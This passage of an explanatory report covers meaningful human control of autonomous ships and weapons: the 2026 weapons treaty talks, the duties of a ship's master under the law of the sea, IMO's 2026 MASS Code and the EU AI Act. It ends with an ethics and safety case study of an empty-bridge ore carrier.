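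Supporters of a treaty made progress in early September 2026, when the convention's expert group agreed on possible elements of an international instrument. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), described the text as weaker than the progress behind it but sufficient to start negotiations. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

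The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva in November and considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which most participating governments supported. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

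The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result and again called for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

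Existing law still applies in the meantime, so a navy that sent out the armed AUV would have to comply with distinction and proportionality. A new instrument's effect would depend on its wording. The UN and the ICRC want to ban weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people, and to restrict others. The expert group has used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is looser than "meaningful human control" and appears in the title of a background paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A government could argue that, for an underwater weapon out of radio contact, the appropriate control is a commander's approval of the target list three weeks before the attack.

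## What do the law of the sea and the 2026 code for autonomous ships require?

The law of the sea requires every ship to have a human master, and probably allows the master to work ashore. Neither the law of the sea nor IMO's 2026 Code mentions meaningful human control, but the Code requires much of what the phrase means, including a master who can intervene. But the Code is voluntary, and it lets each government decide how much time and attention an operator needs.

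### Is meaningful human control already a rule at sea?

International law comes mainly from treaties and custom. A custom binds states when they generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. Mandrioli looked for signs of a custom requiring meaningful human control of navigation and found no state or international organisation that had declared such a requirement. The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, had sent governments a questionnaire about autonomous ships, and none of them mentioned the idea in reply. Mandrioli concludes that no custom is forming.

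A rule could still be implicit in the treaties that already govern shipping. Several of them assume that people are on board:

- Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea tells the state where a ship is registered, its flag state, to take the measures needed for safety at sea, including measures on crewing and training.
- The SOLAS Convention, the main treaty on ship safety, requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned".
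- Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" at all times, as well as by any other suitable means.
- Rule 8 requires action to avoid a collision to respect good seamanship. Under Rule 2, following the other rules is no excuse for neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamen would take.

Mandrioli argues that these provisions do not ban uncrewed ships. Their purpose is safety, and they mention people because ships could not sail safely without people when governments wrote the rules. Inferring from this that the law requires human control would be circular. Mandrioli compares autonomous ships to new kinds of vehicle on city streets, which may fit badly with existing traffic rules without being illegal in themselves.

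On this reading, the rules require the ship to be as safe as a crewed one. An operator who watches through cameras and listens through microphones arguably keeps a look-out by sight and hearing. This is harder to say of software alone, but if the rule is read according to its purpose, software that notices at least as much as a good sailor could comply. Relying on software that missed small boats would break the rule even if a full crew were on board but not keeping watch. Good seamanship is a harder test, because Rule 2 also covers situations in which a ship must depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and nobody can list all of these in advance.

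### The duty to have a master

Mandrioli finds a stronger argument in the rules on the master. Under Article 94, each ship must be "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. Article 98 requires flag states to make the master help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, go to the rescue of people in distress, and assist the other ship after a collision. The master need not do any of this if it would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. Other treaties give the master duties concerning danger messages, pollution records and the crew's working conditions.

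In Mandrioli's view, all these rules have one human being make the final decisions and answer for them. Crewing rules treat people as a means to safety, so a better means could replace them, but the rules on the master aim to put a person in control, so a ship with nobody in control would defeat their purpose however safe it was.

This contrast is less sharp than Mandrioli suggests, because Article 94 lists the duty to have a master among measures for safety at sea, alongside surveys and navigational equipment. But the same sentence still supports the conclusion, because it always requires a master, while the required number of crew depends on the ship's type and equipment, which leaves room to argue that the appropriate number on board is zero. A flag state therefore can't dispense with the master merely by showing that the ship is safe without one.

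This duty still falls well short of meaningful human control. The text of Article 94 does not clearly rule out putting one master in charge of ten ships and informing them of each collision only afterwards. That master would have authority and could be held accountable, but would lack the time and means to affect what happens.

### Can the master be ashore, or be a programmer?

Mandrioli sets out three ways to read the requirement. If only control from on board counts, every ship without a crew is unlawful. If control from anywhere counts, a remotely controlled ship is lawful but a fully autonomous one is not. If writing the software counts as control, even a fully autonomous ship has a master, namely its programmer.

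Most of the scholars Mandrioli reviews accept that a person ashore can be the master, though a few disagree. The treaties support the majority view fairly well, since they refer to command and charge and mostly don't specify where the master must be.

A few writers have suggested treating the programmer as the master. Mandrioli objects that this would make the principle meaningless, because every autonomous ship has a programmer. There are also practical objections. Few programmers have the qualifications in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering that Article 94 requires. A master who hears a distress call also has to judge whether helping would put the ship in serious danger. Someone who finished the software a year earlier can't make that judgment, although they may share responsibility for how the ship behaves.

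Mandrioli considers it entirely open which control is "meaningful" at sea, because states had not yet taken positions. He quotes a 2023 draft of IMO's Code, under which the owner of a fully autonomous ship would have to name a person to perform the master's duties. The adopted text is firmer and requires a human master.

### Whom the 2026 Code covers

IMO's safety committee adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The full text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Nearly all the Code's provisions use "should" rather than "shall". The Code supplements the existing treaties, so a ship that follows it must still comply with the collision regulations and the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

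The Code applies to cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, which in practice means ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages. SOLAS counts any ship that is not a passenger ship as a cargo ship, so a large commercial survey ship can qualify. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

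The Code therefore does not cover many of the first vessels to use autonomous technology. The harbour ferry is excluded because it carries passengers, the under-ice research vehicle because it is not a surface ship, and Yara Birkeland because it sails between two Norwegian ports. National authorities can draw on the Code for such vessels, but IMO has not asked them to do so for passenger ferries or underwater craft.

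### The master, the operator and the override

Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. Each new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

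Under the Code, if anyone is on board, the master should be too. A company that keeps two sailors on a cargo ship to look after the engines therefore can't move the master ashore. Under the Code's chapter on rescue, a crewless ship should be able to shelter people it has picked up. Read literally, the clause on masters would require the ship to have one on board as soon as it rescued someone. The drafters were presumably thinking only of planned passengers and crew.

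Operators must be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control.

Under the most demanding sentence in the Code, those in charge should always be ready to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No operator can meet this literally, because a takeover always carries some risk. Even an operator with a single ship had only about a minute to spare in the takeover budget worked out earlier. The sentence makes more sense as an instruction to designers not to rely on takeovers that people can't manage.

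The Code requires more than supervision of the route. The navigation system should not be able to use a new or modified voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. The software can then steer within set limits around the planned route, and should alert the master if conditions require a departure from it. The master, who has the most time to think, therefore makes decisions such as whether to avoid a fishing ground full of drift nets.

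### Remote operations centres

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and each ship needs its own document stating the minimum staff. A centre with several ships must also have a plan for dividing up watches and other tasks, and every flag state involved must approve that plan. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but operators should be able to pass one ship's alarms to another workstation. In an emergency, "dedicated human operators", including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A company that assigns three ships to one person would therefore need somebody else on call.

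Only one location may control a ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which location has control. If the centre loses power or someone breaks into its computers, the ship must not enter an unsafe state. The connection between ship and centre should survive any single failure, and if it degrades, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary.

Remote operators must have at least the qualifications required by the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote work. The video game players in the canal ferry experiment would not qualify, which is reasonable because the experiment did not test how they would handle a fire or a distress call.

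### Envelope, fallback and risk assessment

To get a certificate, the company has to describe the ship's operational envelope. The suggested limits in IMO's template include a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its own limits.

The company should be able to test how the ship enters each fallback state and recovers from it. The risk assessment may show that more than one independent fallback state has to be available at any time. A fallback state must not create an "intolerable risk". The Code defines this only as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. If no fallback state works, the company's contingency plans apply.

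The risk assessment should cover ordinary breakdowns, cyberattacks, and events that disable several systems at once. Designers should remove hazards where they can and otherwise add independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk. The flag state then compares the design with the test results. Simulations can supplement full-scale trials but should not replace them. A ship may start work during the trials on a provisional certificate, which limits where and for how long it may operate.

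A plan to send a crewless cargo ship across a stretch of ocean where it would be out of contact for two days would conflict with the Code's requirements for intervention, because the master would be unable to intervene during that time. This would be true even if the ship's software were excellent and its fallback states well tested. The Code treats a brief loss of contact differently, as a failure for which the company must prepare. For merchant ships, the Code thus largely rejects the arrangement in which a person decides only when and how to use the system.

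### How far does the Code adopt the two principles?

The Code has provisions on each of the six conditions for meaningful human control, but it often leaves the hardest part to the flag state.

| Condition | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Operators understand the system and train on the ship's equipment | How to show that they know what the software can't detect |
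| Authority | The master keeps overriding authority | How this works when a separate company runs the control centre |
| Means | An independent override and a reliable connection | How much delay on the link is acceptable |
| Time | "Ample time" to understand and take over | How many minutes that is |
| Ability | Seafarers' qualifications, enough rest and a manageable workload | How many ships one person may supervise |
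| Answerability | One master at a time, and records kept for at least 30 days | How to divide blame between master, owner and supplier |

The company in the fishing boat example would have violated the Code by not training its operator on the software's limits and by letting the ship into waters where those limits mattered. The Code therefore adopts the principle of meaningful human control in substance. Its main weakness is in the last row of the table. Software should be traceable to the organisations that develop and operate it, but the master is "responsible for the safe operation" of the ship at all times. A company could use that provision to turn the master into a moral crumple zone.

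The Code's standard is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". This standard leaves out the benefits of the voyage, so the Code does not adopt the risk-benefit principle. The Code also sets no limit on individual risk and no price for preventing a death, whereas the guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment set both.

It also doesn't specify which conventional ship to use for comparison or whose deaths to count. The central paragraph on risk assessment mentions people on board, the environment and the safety of the ship itself, but not people on other vessels. A company could read this as permission to concentrate on the people on board. The owner of the cargo ship with a crew of two could then present the change as an improvement, even though it puts other seafarers in greater danger.

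Other parts of the Code count against that reading. One of its objectives is for all ships to coexist safely without "negatively impacting each other", and the Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. A flag state could reasonably refuse the ship with two crew on these grounds, but another could approve it, and owners can choose where to register their ships.

### Criticisms and replies

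The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records several objections from governments. The Cook Islands thought the draft gave too little weight to the human element, and asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Seafarers' unions share this worry. In a 2018 survey of maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, more than 80% saw automation as a threat to seafaring jobs, and about as many thought crewless, remotely controlled ships would threaten safety at sea.

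The first part of the Cook Islands' objection is only partly fair, because the adopted text covers fatigue, stress, training and the design of equipment around its users. The second part stands, because the Code does not address the people whose jobs disappear. Its defenders can reply that employment policy does not belong in a safety code, but then some other body has to take on the task, and IMO has not named one.

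Another delegation objected to a clause that lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the ship's bridge, arguing that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this. The clause is meant to apply the watchkeeping rules to people ashore, which is sensible. But it could also make it easier to leave the ship's bridge empty, since a flag state might accept a watch ashore in place of one on board. The working group kept the clause but left its use to the flag state's discretion.

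One state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability for ships with more autonomy. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. The same state repeated that it has the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so a flag state's approval may not get a ship into every port.

Liam Talbot raises more practical questions in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by IMarEST, an institute for marine engineers and scientists. He asks how a ship can recognise that it is nearing the limits of its safe operation, and what evidence would show that its fallback behaviour remains safe. These questions are much harder to answer for a harbour tug among crewed traffic than for a coastal survey boat. Talbot doesn't see them as arguments against the Code, but he warns that regulators and companies may each develop their own answers. He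 proposes a shared method that links each requirement to the functions that satisfy it, the evidence for those functions and the organisations responsible for that evidence.

The Code is open in this way because IMO chose to set goals and leave the technical solutions to designers. In IMarEST's *MASS Code*, Panos Stavrakakis defends this choice by arguing that detailed rules can be a huge barrier to efficiency and safety. A rule requiring a particular camera, for instance, could discourage owners from installing a better sensor. But goals work well only if the regulator can tell whether a ship meets them. Some delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships, and those countries may have to rely heavily on what the company tells them.

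### The timetable to a binding code

IMO plans to start writing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. Before that, governments and companies are to report their experience with the voluntary version. In May, IMO's working group ran out of time to design this reporting phase, and the committee is due to take it up in December 2026. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and may revisit the date.

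The experience gathered by then will be too limited to show whether the ships are safe. A ship that sailed without stopping from July 2026 to the start of 2028 would log about 13,000 hours. Reaching the 300,000 accident-free hours calculated earlier would take 23 such ships, all with the same software. Reports could still be very useful if they included every human intervention, every entry into a fallback state and how long each takeover took. Those events are far more common than accidents, and IMO could use the data to replace "ample time" with a figure.

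### Does the EU's AI Act apply to ships?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk AI systems. It also asks that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Code doesn't mention explicitly.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, does not apply directly to equipment covered by the Marine Equipment Directive, because the Act exempts that equipment from most of its requirements for high-risk systems. Instead, Article 105 requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it sets technical standards for marine equipment that uses AI for safety. Later standards could therefore require human oversight on ships, but a shipowner can't yet cite Article 14 as the rule for a collision-avoidance system covered by the directive.

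The directive covers equipment that international conventions require flag states to approve, so a new autonomous navigation system may not be on its list as long as IMO's Code remains voluntary. The Act also has a list of high-risk uses, but its entry on critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not shipping. Another entry covers software that monitors and evaluates workers. A program that rates the alertness of control-centre operators for their employer could therefore fall under Article 14 even if the program that steers their ships does not.

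## How can a design be ethically defended?

A design is ethically defensible if the people responsible for it can justify it to everyone it affects. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test by defining the use of a system as ethically acceptable if no one it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Somebody will object to almost any ship, so an objection counts against the design only if it is reasonable.

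A safe ship can still have a design that is hard to defend ethically. Suppose a crewless cargo ship has fewer accidents than a comparable crewed one. Its remote operators work alone through the night, under contracts that make them answerable for whatever the software does. Fishers who call the ship by radio get no reply. After a fire, a coastguard team climbs aboard and can't find out how to stop the propeller. These problems may never show up in the accident figures, but each group has a reasonable complaint. A second operator, a radio that somebody answers and a marked stop switch near the boarding ladder would cost little, so it would be hard to justify leaving them out.

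### An empty bridge in the open ocean

In June 2026, four companies agreed to study a 325,000-tonne ore carrier whose crew would stay aboard but could leave the bridge unattended on the open ocean under certain low-risk conditions, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). Polaris Shipping, which owns the ship, will use its own records, including crews' response times, to work out where the limits should lie. Avikus will specify the navigation system, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will adapt the ship's design, and ABS, which certifies ships, will review the plan's safety and compare it with current rules. The project aims to improve safety and reduce hours of labour, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

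Many ships already set a precedent by leaving their engine rooms unattended at night, with an alarm to call the duty engineer if something goes wrong. But if an engine stops in mid-ocean, the crew usually has hours to repair it, whereas a ship that fails to detect a yacht may hit it within minutes.

The companies have not published a case for the empty bridge. The sections below work out what one would need, with illustrative figures.

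### Who is affected?

Value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed at the University of Washington, starts with the people a technology affects, including those who never use it. Designers find out what matters to these people and then examine how each technical choice would help or harm them.

An empty bridge affects the ship's officers, the rest of the crew, people in fishing boats and yachts, and anyone in distress who needs a passing ship to notice them. Far from land, a merchant ship may be the only rescuer within reach. When the Polaris ore carrier Stellar Daisy sank in the South Atlantic in 2017, a merchant ship rescued the only two survivors.

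Polaris would need to show that it has identified all these groups and understood their concerns. It could gather the evidence by interviewing officers, fishing associations, sailing clubs and rescue centres. However, the people most at risk may be the hardest to reach. A crew from a distant fishing port may never hear of the study, and a sailing club can't represent their concerns.

### Dividing the work

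Besides steering and keeping a lookout, an officer on watch answers the radio, checks the fire alarm panel, follows the weather and decides when to wake the master. If the bridge is empty, somebody or something else has to do each of these jobs.

*Safety by Design* (Bjørneseth, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026), an open-access book on automation and remote operations, covers methods for this stage. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* summarises the book's chapter on human control. Designers should involve operators from the start, analyse their tasks and workload, and test alarms and displays under realistic conditions. They should also study how people actually do the work, which often differs from the written procedure.

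Polaris could claim that someone or something still performs every task on the bridge. To support this, researchers could record everything officers do on ordinary voyages and check that the new arrangement covers each task. For example, calls on the distress channel could go to a duty officer's cabin.

The plan to save labour could undermine the case for an empty bridge. If officers use the extra hours to sleep, they will probably respond better to an alarm. But if Polaris sails with one officer fewer, the others will have more to do during the day, and the alarm may wake someone who is exhausted. The case therefore has to specify how many officers the ship carries and how much they rest.

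### Finding dangerous commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) finds hazards by treating accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, the commands sent and the information returned. For each command, they consider four ways it could be dangerous, work out what might cause each one and write a requirement to prevent it.

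The method can find problems even when every part works as intended. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes it as useful for complex systems whose potential failures are not immediately obvious. The method suits the ore carrier because ABS expects the main difficulty to be how the navigation system, the ship's design and sea conditions affect one another.

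Take the command that calls an officer to the bridge:

| What could go wrong | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No call when the ship needs one | The software fails to detect a yacht | Keep an officer on the bridge wherever the sensors could miss small boats |
| A call when the ship doesn't need one | False alarms every night teach officers to ignore them | Return to normal watches if false alarms exceed a set limit |
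| A call at the wrong time | The alarm sounds three minutes before a collision | Set a minimum warning time |
| A call that ends too soon or lasts too long | An officer silences the alarm from bed and falls asleep again | Put the only button that silences it on the bridge |

Polaris could claim to have a safeguard against each of these failures, and support the claim by testing every safeguard on board. But the analysis would only show that the software might miss a yacht, not how often it does. In the doctoral thesis *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, Hoem (2022) considers accurate numerical estimates of risk unfeasible for such ships because there is little experience with them and their software is complex.

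### Rehearsing the alarm

The Crisis Intervention and Operability study (CRIOP) is a method from Norway's offshore oil industry for checking control rooms. In its scenario analysis, operators and designers go through an imagined emergency and ask at each point whether the person in charge could notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out.

Hoem adapted this analysis for ships supervised from shore and tried it on a prototype control-room display for an urban passenger ferry, aiming to improve the design while designers could still change it. Hoem criticises the common practice of assessing risk separately from design, which turns safety into a check after the fact. The ferry was a single case study, and Hoem says the method needs further testing.

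For the ore carrier, the scenario might start with an alarm at ten past three in the morning. The duty officer wakes, turns on the cabin light and runs up to a dark bridge. Their eyes need several minutes to adjust, so at first they can't see a small boat's lights through the window. A table of dangerous commands could easily omit this problem, but an experienced officer taking part in the analysis would probably point it out. Dim red lighting in the cabin and stairway would help.

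Defending this design means showing that an officer can take over within the warning time. Surprise night drills with officers who are really asleep would be good evidence. Estimates of the time an officer needs range from about three minutes, in the survey of captains by Wróbel and colleagues, to the ten minutes that Johnsen and Park say a crisis can take.

If the officer needs ten minutes and the loaded ship needs another four to turn clear, the alarm has to sound 14 minutes before a collision. If two ships are approaching each other at 14 knots each, they will be 6.5 nautical miles apart at that point. If the other vessel is a yacht approaching at six knots, it will be 4.7 nautical miles away. Radar normally detects a large ship well before then, but it may not pick up a fibreglass yacht in a heavy swell until it is much closer. The software would then have to avoid the yacht by itself,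 and Polaris could not count the officer as a safeguard.

### Choosing the envelope and the fallback state

Polaris might allow an empty bridge only when the ship is more than 50 nautical miles from land, visibility is good, waves are low, no other vessel is within 12 nautical miles, and two rested officers are on call. It would have to show that the risk is low whenever these conditions hold.

The best evidence would come from voyages on which officers stay on the bridge while the software runs. The officers would record every boat they see, and researchers would compare those records with the software's detections. If the software missed none of 300 small boats, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Encountering 300 small boats could take years, because the ship would meet few of them on the open ocean.

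Another problem is that the ship relies on its sensors to decide whether the sea is empty. If they miss a yacht, the software will allow the bridge to be empty just when an officer should be there. Polaris could reduce this danger by also using other information, such as the seasons when yachts cross the route or the areas where fishing fleets work.

The ship also needs a fallback state in case nobody answers the alarm. It can't anchor in water several kilometres deep, and if it stops its engine, it may drift side-on to the waves. It might instead slow down, keep its bow into the waves, wake the whole crew and warn nearby vessels by radio. Polaris would need to test this in different weather and with different faults before claiming that it would work. A fault in the navigation software could disable the fallback too, so a separate controller should be able to carry it out.

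The law is another obstacle. The international convention on seafarers' training requires the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. A cabin several decks below is unlikely to qualify.

### Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or ethically acceptable in a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and lists its assumptions so that critics can challenge them. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore installations after the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

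The main claim for the ore carrier might be that, under the stated conditions, the ship is at least as safe with an empty bridge as with an officer on watch. The claims about tasks, alarms, takeovers and fallback states would support it. No amount of evidence can prove the main claim conclusively, because a new finding could still refute one of the claims that support it. For instance, if a drill showed that officers need 20 minutes to take over, the claim about warning times would fail.

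Barker and colleagues regard the safety case as the foundation for showing that an autonomous vessel is safe, but explain that older evidence standards suit predictable software and well-understood hazards. Because an update can change how an autonomous vessel's software behaves, a safety case for the ore carrier should name the software version it covers.

Menon and Alexander propose a separate "ethics case" that refers to the safety case. Its main claim is that the system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its intended use. To support this, the developers show that their engineers followed professional standards and that the rules built into the system fit the law and local norms. They also show that the design preserves the intention behind those rules and that the system behaves accordingly. For a rule such as "keep well clear of small boats", they would need to choose a distance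 and test whether the ship keeps it. Finally, they show that they have dealt with any conflicts as far as is reasonably practicable.

*E-LENS* (2025) starts instead from what a system's users require. This approach is less suitable for ships, because people on a yacht aren't users of a nearby ore carrier but may suffer most from its mistakes.

### An argument from four principles

Porter and colleagues address the fairness of the whole arrangement. Their argument uses four principles, which they adapt from medical ethics:

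- **Beneficence.** Using the system benefits the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence.** It does not cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy.** It does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives.
- **Justice.** The benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.

Transparency supports all four, since nobody can judge the argument without information about the system and the decisions behind it.

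Autonomy includes human control. People who can intervene need enough time, knowledge and skill, and controls within reach. People should also be free from manipulation and deception, and be able to give or refuse informed consent. Where asking everyone is not feasible, a trustworthy regulator may consent for them. The system should also respond to the features of the world that people would want it to, which is close to the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

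The analysts record the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group. A simplified record for the ore carrier might be:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | Fewer night watches | Sudden emergencies, and blame for them | On call while resting |
| Other crew | Better-rested officers | An accident while the bridge is empty | No way to opt out during the voyage |
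| People in small boats | Possibly fewer collisions | The software may miss them | They don't know the bridge is empty |
| People in distress | None | The ship may pass without noticing them | They may be unable to attract attention |
| Polaris and its partners | Lower costs and new business | Lawsuits and lost reputation | None |

Justice then requires three steps, which are stricter than weighing total benefits against total risks. First, the analysts check that no group bears only risk, or bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation. Second, they check that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Third, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what remains and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise.

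The ore carrier fails at the first step because it exposes people in distress to extra risk and gives them no benefit. Polaris could relay distress calls to the duty officer and train the cameras to recognise flares and life rafts. People in distress might even benefit if the cameras detected rafts that a tired officer would miss.

The benefit to people in small boats is less certain. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Even if the software prevents collisions, it could do so with an officer still on the bridge. Polaris therefore has to compare an empty bridge with one that has both the software and an officer. The main benefits of removing the officer are then rest for the officers and savings for the company. These could justify a very small extra risk to other people, but nobody yet knows how large the risk would be.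 For now, Polaris could defend trials with an officer on the bridge much more easily than trials without one.

Porter and colleagues' argument has gaps. They leave responsibility to a separate argument, although it matters a great deal to an officer who was allowed to sleep and was asleep during a collision. They also acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for non-physical harms or limits on autonomy, and their only example is an imaginary robotaxi service.

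### The British industry code

The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024) is a voluntary code, mainly for vessels under 24 metres. It commits companies to responsible and ethical behaviour from vessel design to disposal. Its nine principles cover health and safety, the environment, product safety, customers' information, assurance, exports, operations, compliance with the law, and training. Under the code, companies should assess the risks of every operation, show full regard for other people at sea, and train operators to at least the standard for an equivalent crewed vessel.

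Under the code, the manufacturer and the customer agree on how safe a vessel has to be, but they may not agree to anything unlawful or unethical. The code's conduct principles don't define when a level of safety is unethical. Fishers and rescuers have no part in the agreement, though they may bear much of the risk. Companies could correct this by adding the consultation that Porter and colleagues recommend.

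The latest version, renamed the Guide to Best Practice, has no legal status, but several manufacturers report that clients require compliance with it in contract negotiations, according to the Society of Maritime Industries' *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)*. A customer who cares about ethics can therefore make compliance binding by contract.

### Can the argument become paperwork?

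Writing a safety case can become a box-ticking exercise, as it did for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that those involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

The same could happen to an ethics case, especially since its claims are harder to test. Porter and colleagues warn against using their argument as a checklist, but a warning won't stop a company that only wants a signature. They would count it as a sign of success if the work led to concrete changes and uncovered problems that other methods miss. On the ore carrier, the relayed distress calls and the button on the bridge would be such changes. If hundreds of pages of argument left the design exactly as it was, there would be reason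 to suspect that the company had treated the argument as a checklist.

Polaris could also write down in advance which results would stop the project. For example, it might decide to keep officers on the bridge if the software misses even one boat that they can see within five nautical miles. This would make it much harder to explain away a bad result later.

### Who should judge the design?

Designers understand their ship better than anyone, but they also have a strong motive to believe that it works. Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), writing about the petroleum sector, recommend testing throughout the design process and peer review of every stage. These checks help with technical mistakes but less with assumptions that the whole industry shares, such as the idea that nobody sails a small boat on a particular route.

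In the ore carrier study, ABS is supposed to review the concept independently, but it is also one of the four parties to the agreement. Its review may still be good, but a fisher could reasonably want an opinion from someone who gains nothing if the project succeeds. Porter and colleagues suggest including an independent person, such as an ethicist, and making sure the most vulnerable groups are adequately represented.

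Outside reviewers need access to the raw results of trials and the freedom to publish their disagreements. Otherwise they can only comment on what the company chooses to show them. The four companies plan to publish their findings, which will be much more useful if they include cases where the system failed to detect a boat or an operator was slow to take over.

### Does the software settle moral disputes in advance?

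Menon and Alexander observe that people may not agree on which ethical rules to build into a machine, and that acceptable behaviour varies between societies. Yet developers have to choose the rules long before an emergency. Critics can fairly object that this lets a few engineers settle questions the public still disagrees about.

Whoever sets the sensitivity of the ore carrier's alarm decides how much the officers' rest is worth compared with other people's safety, though the choice can look purely technical. A very sensitive alarm would miss fewer small boats but might wake the officers three times a night, while a less sensitive one would let them sleep better but put people in small boats in more danger. The same setting may apply to every ship in the fleet.

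An owner who decides how many officers to hire makes a similar choice, usually without explaining it, so doing without the software would not avoid the problem. An ethics case can at least state who chose the setting, whom they consulted and when they will review it. Public authorities should decide the rules that affect how ships meet. Menon and Alexander warn that systems with different ethical rules may not work well together, and two ships could collide because each expects the other to give way.

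Designers can also leave some questions open. The master on board the ore carrier can decide whether the crew should risk their lives to rescue strangers in a storm, provided somebody wakes the master in time. Nobody can make that decision on a crewless vessel that is out of contact, so its designers have to settle more of these questions before it leaves.
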